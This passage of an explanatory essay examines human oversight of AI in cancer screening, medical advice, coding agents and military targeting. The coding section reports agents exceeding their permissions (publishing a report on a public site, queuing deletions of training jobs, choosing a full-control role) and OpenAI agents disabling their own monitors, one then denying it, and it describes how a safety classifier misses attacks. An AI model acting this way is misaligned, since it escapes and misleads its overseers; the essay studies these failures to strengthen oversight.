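|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With the software, radiologists found more cancers while doing 44% fewer readings, without wrongly calling back a larger share of healthy women.

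The number of cancers found between screenings is the most important safety measure, because many of them are cancers that the last screening missed. They were no more common with AI, by a standard the researchers set in advance. The difference in the table could be due to chance, and the true rate with AI could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher than without it. Screening with AI found about seven more cancers for each one fewer found between screenings. Some of these extra cancers would probably have appeared later, but others might never have caused harm, and finding those exposes women to treatment they don't need. The trial didn't measure how often that happened, or whether the AI saved lives.

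Several features of the workflow may have helped radiologists keep control. The score changed how many radiologists read a mammogram, but it couldn't clear a woman or call her back by itself. A wrongly high score only led to an unnecessary second reading, and a radiologist still looked at the images after a wrongly low one. Radiologists could also check a suspicious area directly. The screening programme could count the cancers that appeared later and compare them with those in a group screened without AI. This check didn't depend on the software, and it covered missed cancers as well as false alarms.

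The trial compared two complete workflows, so it can't show which of these features mattered. It also tested software that was working well, whereas Schlicker and colleagues tested a system that was failing. If the Swedish software had suddenly started giving cancers low scores, most of those mammograms would have had one reader instead of two, and the low score might have made that reader search less carefully. The good average result is little evidence of how quickly anyone would have noticed the problem.

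The saving in work also creates pressure to remove the remaining radiologist from low-risk mammograms. Some eye screening already works without a specialist reading the images on the spot. Sánchez describes a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which an autonomous system detected 87.2% of cases of eye disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without it. Staff at a clinic that uses such a system exercise control by choosing the system and monitoring its results instead of making each decision themselves.

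### What might help doctors catch errors

Training in AI isn't enough to stop bad advice from misleading physicians. In one randomised trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases. Those who received advice with serious errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. Sánchez notes that the trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether they would have done even worse.

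An AI's explanations may not help doctors catch its mistakes. Software often produces them after it has reached its answer, and they may not reflect how it got there. Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation can increase a doctor's trust without making it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Better information about the system's record is more promising. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) compared five ways of presenting an AI's performance in a study of 272 participants. People made better decisions when they saw how the AI had performed on earlier cases like the current one, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. Telling them its overall accuracy didn't improve their decisions. Showing similar cases would help if the system had always been bad at one kind of case, but it would do little against a new fault, because the earlier cases would date from before the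 fault.

Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers monitor results across many patients to catch new faults. Suppose a system's error rate rises from 4% to 10%. A doctor who uses it for ten patients has a 35% chance of seeing no errors (0.9 to the power of 10), and may not recognise the ones that occur. A hospital that checks 200 randomly chosen results should find about 20 errors instead of the usual eight, which would be very unlikely if the rate were still 4%. The hospital needs a reliable way to establish the right answers, such as biopsies or a panel of specialists who haven't seen the AI's output.

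To preserve skills, van de Sande and colleagues propose that doctors regularly work or train with the AI switched off, and that hospitals measure doctors' performance with and without it. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer might also be good practice, although it did not improve accuracy in the heart-sound experiment. Nobody has yet shown that these steps prevent deskilling, but measuring performance separately would at least reveal it.

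Doctors also need to be free to act on their doubts. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with an AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. Doctors who follow bad advice can also be liable for the wrong diagnosis. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article in which Sokol recommends that doctors record why they accepted or rejected the AI's suggestion, and give a reason other than "the software suggested it". Hospitals could then count how often doctors disagree with the software and investigate if that number suddenly changes.

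## Code generators

Code generators began almost as limited as breast-screening software, which can only score X-rays. They suggested the next few words of a program, which a programmer could accept or ignore. Within a few years, companies were letting them write whole programs, run them and release them to customers. Branwen's economic argument predicts this change, because someone who asks for code usually wants a working program rather than advice on writing one.

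Today's code generators are general language models that people use for a specialised task, but that narrow use doesn't limit what they can do once they can type commands. A Go engine can only choose a point on the board, whereas a coding agent with access to a command line can do almost anything its user could do on the same computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three things that the company's coding agent tried to do during routine internal tasks before an automatic check stopped it. After failing to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public website. In a long session, it queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors. When someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing records, it chose a role with full control of the account.

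Code generators are superhuman in speed and volume, but their accuracy is harder to rank. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, many of the company's staff judge that Claude's code was worse than human-written code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. AI is far ahead on some tasks with a clear score. In one test, the goal is to make a small training program run faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast, while Claude Mythos Preview achieved an average speedup of about 52 times in April 2026.

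### From a suggested line to a night's work

Suppose a programmer is writing a function that recognises leap years. As she types, an early code generator suggests completing the line with a rule that counts every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. The rule is wrong for 1900 and 2100, because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400.

The programmer is in a strong position on all five questions about control set out earlier. The generated line does nothing until she accepts it and runs the program. She can test it on 1900, take as long as she likes, ignore it without offending anyone, and delete it later. The main danger is that she accepts a wrong line because it looks right and she is in a hurry.

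By 2025, agents could write and edit entire files. The programmer now asks for a feature and gets back a complete change. A colleague reviews it as a pull request, which shows every line the change would add or remove, and a person still has to merge it into the shared program. But the leap-year rule is now one line among 600, and the AI has also written tests for 2023 and 2024, which pass. The reviewer could spend hours checking the rest, but other changes are waiting. Objecting delays a colleague and may look bad if managers reward output. Version-control software keeps every earlier version of the code, so anyone can restore one, but that won't recall the letters the program has already sent to customers with the wrong dates.

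Agents now edit, test and sometimes deploy programs in sessions that last for hours. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* started a session at 10 p.m. The agent worked until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests, which people could still review in the morning. If a company also lets the agent deploy its code, a mistake such as a wrong leap-year rule can reach customers before anyone has read the code.

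In such a session, the agent carries out the actions and the person is at best on the loop, watching and able to intervene. The main check may be tests that the agent wrote itself. The agent's questions arrive while the person is doing other work or asleep. Saying no interrupts a job that the person wants finished. Some mistakes, such as posting a password publicly, cannot be undone.

This way of working has spread quickly. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, and that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with signs of agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

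### More code than people can read

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before the company released Claude Code in February 2025. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects similar figures from other companies: 80% at OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman in an interview, and 75% of new code at Google, where engineers approve it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier Google figure of 50%. The companies may not all count the same way.

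The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since a longer program isn't necessarily a better one. But length is a fairly good measure of how much work it takes to read the code.

The other numbers in this example are assumptions. Suppose that in 2024 each engineer wrote 100 lines a day by hand and a colleague read them all, at a careful pace of 200 lines an hour. In 2026, the engineer merges 800 lines a day, of which the AI wrote 640. The engineer knew the earlier code from writing it, but now has to read the AI's 640 lines to learn what they do, and the colleague has to read all 800.

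| | 2024 | 2026 | If output doubles again |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lines merged per engineer per day | 100 | 800 | 1,600 |
| AI-written lines that the engineer must read | 0 | 640 | 1,280 |
| A colleague's lines that the engineer must review | 100 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Hours of careful reading per day | 0.5 | 7.2 | 14.4 |

If engineers can read carefully for four hours a day, they get through 800 lines, or 200 an hour. Each merged line needs to be read 1.8 times on average, so careful review would limit each engineer to about 444 merged lines a day (800 / 1.8), a little over four times the 2024 level. To merge 800 lines a day, the 2026 workload, they must skip 44% of the reading or read almost twice as fast. Engineers who can read 400 lines an hour could just about handle that workload, but not another doubling.

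Some of this code needs little attention, so the real burden may be lighter. But Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that review is already the bottleneck at the company. Anthropic calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, which Branwen's argument also relied on.

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs that reviewers were reading less. They examined more than 2,000 open-source AI projects, comparing the first quarter of 2024 with late 2025 and the first half of 2026. Among changes with no sign of AI use, the share that another person formally reviewed stayed at about 80%. But by June 2026, the number of comments reviewers wrote per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of its early-2024 level for these changes and 36% for changes with traces of AI.

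Over the same period, the median regular contributor's output nearly tripled, rising by 183%. If reviewers had written the same number of comments as before, the rate would have fallen to about 35% of its earlier level. So they may be giving each change as much attention as before, or a little more, but spreading it over many more lines. Fewer comments could also mean that the code is cleaner, or that automated reviewers now make the routine remarks. The figures are a warning sign, but they don't prove that people have stopped checking.

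Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher said that staff have no real choice but to have a second copy of a model read what the first produced.

### What a click on "approve" is worth

Pull requests come after the work is done. To keep people in control while an agent is working, developers made it ask permission before every command or file change.

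Users approve nearly every permission request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an approval rate of 93%, and the company's August 2026 figure is 97%. Anthropic blames approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. But we can't tell from an approval rate how many people approved without looking. If 97% of the requests were harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97%.

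In one experiment, a research company hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with Claude Code. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

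These testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been more careless than people whose own files are at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that permission requests don't work, because users who turn them off let the agent do more. Even so, a 5% catch rate for an obviously dangerous command is very poor, and real users don't seem to value the requests, since a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

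In August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent stopped asking individual customers and small teams for permission by default. In the new default, called auto mode, a second AI system (a classifier) examines risky actions and blocks those it judges dangerous. The classifier blocked 89% of the commands in the experiment. After a block, the agent usually tries something safer, but it goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend auto mode to most of its other Claude apps.

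For most actions, this moves the person from in the loop to on the loop. People gave up nominal control they hardly used and got a check that works better on average. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% included a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, against 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people chose their own mode and those doing riskier work may have kept manual approval on.

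Users do engage with some requests, and they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. Many who reject a plan are probably changing their minds about what they want, not catching errors. But a plan at least concerns something they know about, whereas to judge a request to run a command, they have to work out what the command will do.

### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

Better questions won't help if programmers become less able to answer them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Bainbridge made the same argument about process plant operators, whose skills faded when they only watched, but Mitchell and colleagues think agents make the problem worse. An agent produces plans, explanations and commands faster than anyone can read them, and they come from parts of the system that may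 change or disappear. The overseer is also usually the user, who is supposed to stop the agent but wants the job finished.

Their evidence about programmers mostly concerns how people work with agents, and doesn't show that anybody has lost a skill. They cite *"I'm not reading all of that"*, by Catalan and colleagues, and a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The developers in the second study had become so distant from the code that they struggled to find and fix even simple problems.

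Randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues describe, come closer to measuring the harm. Developers had to learn a new programming library, a collection of ready-made code. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading code and finding faults, and on average they weren't significantly faster. The speed result probably doesn't apply to today's much stronger agents, but the loss of understanding may well be greater with them, because they leave the programmer less to work out. The experiments measured how well developers learned something new, not whether they lost skills they already had. As in medicine, the greatest risk may be to people who have never done the job without AI.

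Mitchell and colleagues also describe how careless approvals could change the agents themselves. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on what users approve. When a tired user approves a confident summary that is easy to skim, training on that approval encourages more such summaries, which the next user checks even less, even if no one intends this. Drexler's seductive adviser similarly scores well by being persuasive, but here the advice includes the agent's account of its own work.

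One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned not to trust everything a search engine found. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a plan that is already under way. They add that agents are changing faster than people can learn their weaknesses. That seems right for now, though it wouldn't hold if progress slowed. Another objection is that better explanations and records would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that a tired person may not read an explanation, and that a wrong explanation can mislead the person who does.

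The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose include regular work without AI, enforced breaks, and separating the person who reviews the work from anyone who benefits from its approval. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether the reviewer notices, much as the experiment with dangerous commands did. They acknowledge that an employer could use the same records to spy on staff or judge their performance. They recommend having people record their own view before seeing the AI's, though this made no overall difference in the heart-sound experiment.

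### Auditing what programmers understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose to test the people instead of the code. In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose an important piece of work at an AI company, such as a change to how it trains its models. They study it, then call in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, those people have to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They can use software to display the code, but not to answer the questions. Auditors examining the leap-year function might ask how it handles 1900.

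Someone in the team must be able to answer questions on each important point, but no single person has to know everything. The team must understand the design and the code in depth and be familiar with the results. It doesn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody can yet do that well. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the work until the team has learned what it didn't know. Repeated failures lead to stricter measures, including withdrawing earlier releases.

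Auditors can't examine everything, so they take a sample. If a team doesn't properly understand a quarter of its work, the chance that 17 randomly chosen audits all miss the problem is 0.75 to the power of 17, or less than 1%. If only 5% of the work is affected, it takes 90 audits to bring that chance below 1%. Random audits are therefore good at finding a general loss of understanding but could easily miss one badly understood component, unless something else leads the auditors to it.

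Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits at a leading AI company. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of at least 22 audits over about three months. They estimate that it would take around 1,000 hours of the auditors' time, or about 45 hours per audit, and 150 hours of the company's, not counting preparation such as onboarding. A company with billions to spend on AI can afford this, but an ordinary software firm probably can't. The auditors also have to know as much as the people they question, and they may ask gentler questions if the company pays them or can end their access.

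An audit of whether a team understands the code it merges would give managers a reason to leave people time to read it. Without an audit, a team that merges more code than it understands looks productive until something breaks. An audit wouldn't make the code correct, because a team can understand its work and still make mistakes.

### How automation could improve oversight

Chan and colleagues think automation could either help or harm oversight. They define an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. A company can therefore review more than ever and still have a wider gap, if its agents produce even more work that needs reviewing.

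Automation can narrow the gap in several ways. Researchers who no longer write routine code have more time to check it. Agents leave detailed logs that an employer can search at any time, whereas few people would accept being monitored that closely. Better agents might make fewer mistakes. AI can also help people understand complicated systems, much as modern programming languages let programmers write large programs without following every instruction the processor runs.

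There is some evidence that an automated reviewer can catch bugs that human engineers miss. Anthropic now has one read every proposed code change. The company tested it on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website before they reached users. Human engineers had written that code and missed those bugs. But the test was based on known incidents, and it doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised or how well it finds mistakes in code written by a similar model.

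Chan and colleagues list more ways for automation to widen the gap. A company may use the time it saves to develop more capable AI instead of checking the AI it has. It may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Faster progress also makes each decision more important. Chan and colleagues want companies to measure these effects, for example by tracking how researchers spend their time and by investigating which mistakes got past human and automated review. But Bodkin and colleagues point out that a company can't tell from such figures when it has automated too much.

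Logs and monitors also help only while they are running. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had disabled or weakened their monitoring systems. One then denied it, as ABC News reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The company had no satisfying explanation and hadn't determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

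Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that the agents were doing internal coding tasks and that OpenAI didn't rate these incidents among its most severe. The incidents matter because companies are replacing approvals with monitoring, so an agent that can switch off its monitor can remove the main way people would learn of a mistake. The denial also shows that asking the agent what it did isn't an independent check. Whichever explanation is right, control requires the monitor to run somewhere the agent can't change.

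### What could replace line-by-line approval

**Automated tests** run the program and compare its output with the right answer. They are quick and consistent, and their results don't depend on whether the code looks convincing. But a test covers only the cases that somebody thought of. In the leap-year example, the AI's tests for 2023 and 2024 pass whether the rule is right or wrong. A formal proof could cover every year, though someone would still have to state the calendar's rules correctly. Tests are a much better check if a person, or at least a separate team, decides what to test before the agent starts, and if the agent can't edit the tests.

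**Restricted permissions** limit the damage an agent can do even if nobody notices a mistake. In a sandbox, an isolated part of a computer, an agent can't delete a company's database because it has no access to the database. This restores some of the safety of a narrow system, which people can rely on to produce only outputs from a short list. But useful work often needs more access. Anthropic says that each new ability takes effort to set up and that giving the agent network access breaks the isolation.

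Users tend to loosen restrictions that get in their way. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules to let certain commands run without approval. Most of those rules were so broad that they allowed practically anything. Limits are therefore more likely to last if an administrator sets them and individual users can't remove them.

**Reversible changes** let people check an AI's work afterwards. Claude Code's auto mode doesn't send edits within a project to the classifier, because users can inspect them later and restore the old version. This leaves more attention for actions that users can't undo. The approach works only if a saved version exists, so the classifier now checks whether the user has saved their work before a command that might discard it. Somebody also has to notice a mistake while it is still easy to undo. By the time they do, other programs may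 depend on the faulty change, and customers may have acted on its results.

**A second AI system used as a reviewer** can read everything, and in the experiment it caught far more than people did. An earlier version of the reviewer missed 17% of the dangerous actions in a small set of 52 real cases and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. At those rates, it blocks more harmless actions than dangerous ones if fewer than about one action in 200 is dangerous. It is still worth using when a wrongly blocked action usually means one retry and a dangerous one might destroy months of work.

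Anthropic makes both the agent and the classifier that reviews it, so the two may share weaknesses. The company hides the agent's explanations from the classifier to keep them from leading it to a bad decision. But in most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier identified the danger and wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, it treated a request to "clean up" a pull request as permission to overwrite the code's saved history.

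Having a person check the commands as well as the classifier would hardly have helped in the experiment. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those (5%), compared with 15% of the commands the classifier caught. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too, as with the pairs of similar faces in the face recognition study.

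People who search for the classifier's weaknesses can also find some. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the results to strengthen the classifier, which then caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed in a separate set that Anthropic hadn't seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This repair faced an easier test than the repairs to KataGo, which makes it look better by comparison. KataGo's attackers trained against the repaired engine, as a determined attacker would, whereas Apollo made its second set of attacks without training against the strengthened classifier.

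**A short list of actions that always need a person's approval** focuses human attention where it matters most. The list might include deleting customers' data, changing who has access to a system, weakening a monitor and releasing software to the public. If engineers see only these requests, approval fatigue should be less of a problem. But fewer requests won't be enough, because even early in a session the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands. Each request also has to include a plain description of what will happen, such as "this will permanently delete 40,000 customer records", and go to somebody who knows whether the action should be taken.

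Anthropic's classifier never approves sending a company's code or secrets to an outside destination. Users who want to do that have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves, so the agent becomes a tool again for that action. Anthropic also recommends that people personally review important changes to live systems.

Such a list is hard to write well because an agent that can't do something one way will often try another. When Claude failed to upload the report to an internal drive, a rule that named only email would not have stopped it from using a public website. The rule has to describe the result, which is confidential information leaving the company, and the software enforcing it has to detect that result whichever command the agent uses.

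## Military target selection

Armed forces now use software to find and rank targets for air strikes, which cannot be undone. The software is superhuman in speed and volume, but nobody has shown that it is superhuman in accuracy. Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 showed that Maven, the main American system, correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. Air Force Times reports that Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Maven has probably improved since then, but Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir, which makes Maven's main software, declined to comment on how it performed in the 2026 war with Iran.

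On those figures, people reviewing Maven's output can contribute more than people reviewing a chess engine's. By the earlier break-even rule, if a tool is wrong 40% of the time, a reviewer who corrects 60% of its errors improves the results as long as they overturn fewer than 40% of its right answers. But reviewers can do this only if they have time to check the output.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

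Automated target classification contributed to deadly mistakes before machine learning. During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. The Patriot's software classified whatever its radar tracked, using rules that engineers had written. On 23 March 2003, it classified a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radars. The aircraft didn't answer the electronic query that identifies friendly planes, probably because its equipment had failed, and the Patriot crew fired in self-defence.

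The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. The software's criteria for this kind of missile were very broad and were not limited to missiles Iraq was likely to have. The crew had trained to recognise threats but not false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after mistaking it for a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited the heavy missile attacks the designers had expected. But in Iraq the batteries faced only a few enemy missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. With some 60 Patriot units deployed,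 the board estimated that there were millions of possible encounters with friendly aircraft. At an error rate of one in a million, 2.5 million encounters would produce two or three mistaken engagements. The board recommended giving operators more control.

### From a drone video to a strike

A Patriot crew had to judge one track on a screen. Modern targeting software does much more of the work before a person decides. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Maven's main functions.

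1. Sensors collect the data. In 2024, US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 sources. The person who approves the strike can't see what the sensors missed, such as who is inside the warehouse.
2. A computer-vision model draws a yellow box around the truck. The approver looks at the box, and probably not at the hours of video without one.
3. Software puts the truck on a map with other intelligence, including a record that says the warehouse belongs to a militia. The truck now looks like a militia truck. To question that, the approver has to find out who made the record and when.
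4. The truck joins a list of targets in order of priority. The approver now has to decide which target to strike first, and may give less thought to whether the truck belongs on the list.
5. An algorithm ranks the available aircraft and missiles by measures such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The choice is now about how to hit the truck.
6. The approver orders the strike in the same program and watches the result.

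An approver can check the video or the old records at any point, but this takes time and the program doesn't require it. A recruiter who receives a ranked shortlist has the same difficulty.

A correct detection can also mislead a commander, because detecting a vehicle doesn't show who is in it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 American raid on the leader of Islamic State in Barisha, Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The survivor said that he and the two friends killed in the attack were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

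### Lavender, as reported and as denied

In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel's army had used an AI system to mark people in Gaza for assassination. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* says that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. According to Progressive Hub, which reposted the article, the evidence came from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with such systems during the war.

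The officers alleged that the army let them adopt Lavender's lists without checking the intelligence behind them. One said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male (reproduced in Longreads, 2024). This check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man with no link to a militant group. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that the investigation also alleged the army tolerated an error rate of about 10%. The Conversation describes two more systems from +972's reporting, one that picked out buildings to bomb and one that alerted the army when a marked person went home, often to his family.

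The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies much of this. It told the *Guardian* that it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether somebody is one. It described its information systems as tools for analysts and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the IDF also said that Lavender is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups.

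Both sides agree that a database exists and that analysts use it. They disagree about whether it picked out suspects and how closely people checked the results. According to Dawn, the US government said at the time that it had not verified the report. Both accounts of the checking could be partly true, because an army can require an independent examination while its officers spend 20 seconds on it. In that case, the officers were formally in control but had very little control in practice.

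If the reported figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were there by mistake. That doesn't include relatives and neighbours who might die in a strike on somebody correctly identified. Checking the whole list at 20 seconds a name would take 206 hours, or about four hours each for 50 officers. At half an hour a name, they would need a month of 12-hour days. Half an hour may still be too little to establish who somebody is, but officers didn't have to decide in 20 seconds just because the list was long.

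### Maven in the war with Iran

The American record is better documented, though still patchy. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to warfare, at first mostly to find objects in drone video. The project now includes Maven Smart System, Palantir's program for planning and ordering strikes. This system isn't purely specialised. In the war with Iran, it used Anthropic's general language model Claude for language functions, alongside specialised vision models.

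US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day.

In army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven could match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. This is good evidence that Maven saves labour, but weaker evidence about mistakes, because errors such as an out-of-date record don't kill anyone in an exercise.

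On the first day of the war, 28 February 2026, a strike hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. According to KEYT, Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 adults died; some other estimates are lower. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that a US military investigation had provisionally found the United States responsible. The strike reportedly relied on old data that listed the building as part of a naval base.

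Later reports suggest that people had two chances to catch the mistake:

- An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them, but in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder.
- The Pentagon's target-development platform displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored them for "expediency", as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts.

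The Pentagon had not published its findings on the Minab school strike by mid-October. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that officials planned to hold them back until after 3 November at the earliest. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that in the months after the strike, it remained unclear whether AI had played any part in the decision.

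If the reports are accurate, a better AI model might not have saved the school, because the record was already wrong. An independent check was available, and the software displayed warnings to carry it out. A source told The Intercept (2026) that staff normally corroborate a target with other intelligence and examine it, and any civilians nearby, as close to the time of the strike as possible. The warnings apparently didn't prevent staff from skipping this. In Baum and Laux's terms, the warnings worked as a switch that somebody had to use. The platform could have acted as a gate by withholding the target until somebody recorded a fresh check.

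Official reviews say little about whether Maven makes targeting more accurate. An April 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Pentagon's wider plan to connect its sensors and commanders. According to CSIS, the report found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide the plan, didn't track progress towards concrete goals and had "limited awareness" of lessons from its experiments.

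### Minutes per target

The average time available for each target is the reviewers' total working minutes divided by the number of targets. Twenty people each working a 12-hour shift have 14,400 minutes in total. If they review 1,000 targets, each target gets 14.4 minutes on average.

Two thousand people would have 24 hours of staff time for each of the same 1,000 targets. But Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said that before such software, analysts spent 97% of their time collecting data and only 3% analysing it. At that rate, each target would get about 43 minutes of analysis. The table uses Cukor's rough figure as if it were exact, and is based on the generous assumption that people with Maven spend all their time on analysis.

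| Cell | Targets per day | Minutes of analysis per target |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2,000 people without Maven | 1,000 | 43 |
| 20 people with Maven | 1,000 | 14 |
| 60 people with Maven | 1,000 | 43 |
| 20 people with Maven | 342 | 42 |
| 20 people with Maven | 100 | 144 |

The staffing figures are illustrative, and the older cell never had to handle so many targets. But they show that Maven can give people more or less time to think about each target, depending on how many people remain and how many targets they get. Sixty people, 3% of the old staff, could keep up the old amount of analysis.

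Averages across a whole cell can also hide how little time commanders have to approve strikes. If one commander at a time has to approve every strike, 1,000 targets in 24 hours leave 86 seconds for each. Even at the war's average pace, the commander would have just over four minutes. Commanders can share the work or approve targets in groups, and planners may have studied many of the targets for months before the war. But Minab suggests that an old file can't replace a recent check. If a recent check takes half an hour per target, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 42 people. A military that can strike 1,000 targets in a day seems able to spare that many people.

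### Whether the saved time goes into care or into more strikes

Defenders of these systems argue that people used to miss important information. General Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left a lot of information unused because it had too few analysts. Some of that information might have shown that a target was a mistake. Stanley wants software to process the data quickly and people to supply context and legal judgement, so that each catches the other's errors. CSIS goes further, saying that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour. It bases this on what the program lets users do, such as check the AI's labels, not on measurements of how well they do it under pressure. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that existing tests of AI models reveal little about over-reliance or loss of skill in military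 operations. In medical experiments, people have often followed bad advice even when they had time to check it.

Critics object that armies use the extra speed to strike more. The head of an Israeli intelligence unit wrote in a book that people are a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. Someone who sees approval as a bottleneck will want to shorten the approval process, much as Branwen's economic argument predicts for businesses. Israel announced that it had struck 11,000 targets in the first 23 days of its bombing of Gaza, or about 478 a day. Airwars, which records civilian casualties, calculates that the United States and Israel together struck more than twice as many targets a day in the first four days of the war with Iran.

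These figures show that armies can now strike very quickly, but not that AI made each strike less careful. A country may strike more targets because it has prepared a long list, or because it wants to end a war sooner. Shabibi's study, which Airwars published, found that civilian harm rose after Maven came into use in Somalia, with no evidence that the AI had reduced it. That counts against the claim that such tools protect civilians. It doesn't show that Maven caused the rise, because the United States had also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017.

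Better evidence would require records of which strikes used AI. When reporters asked about American strikes in Iraq in 2024 that had killed civilians, the Pentagon said it was impossible to determine whether AI was involved, according to Tech Policy Press. Hurricane forecasters can compare a model's errors with their own because they keep every forecast. Without similar records, an army can't tell whether its software, its reviewers or the two together make the fewest mistakes. Even with records, it would have to investigate what it hit, and it might wrongly count a dead civilian as a militant.

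### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

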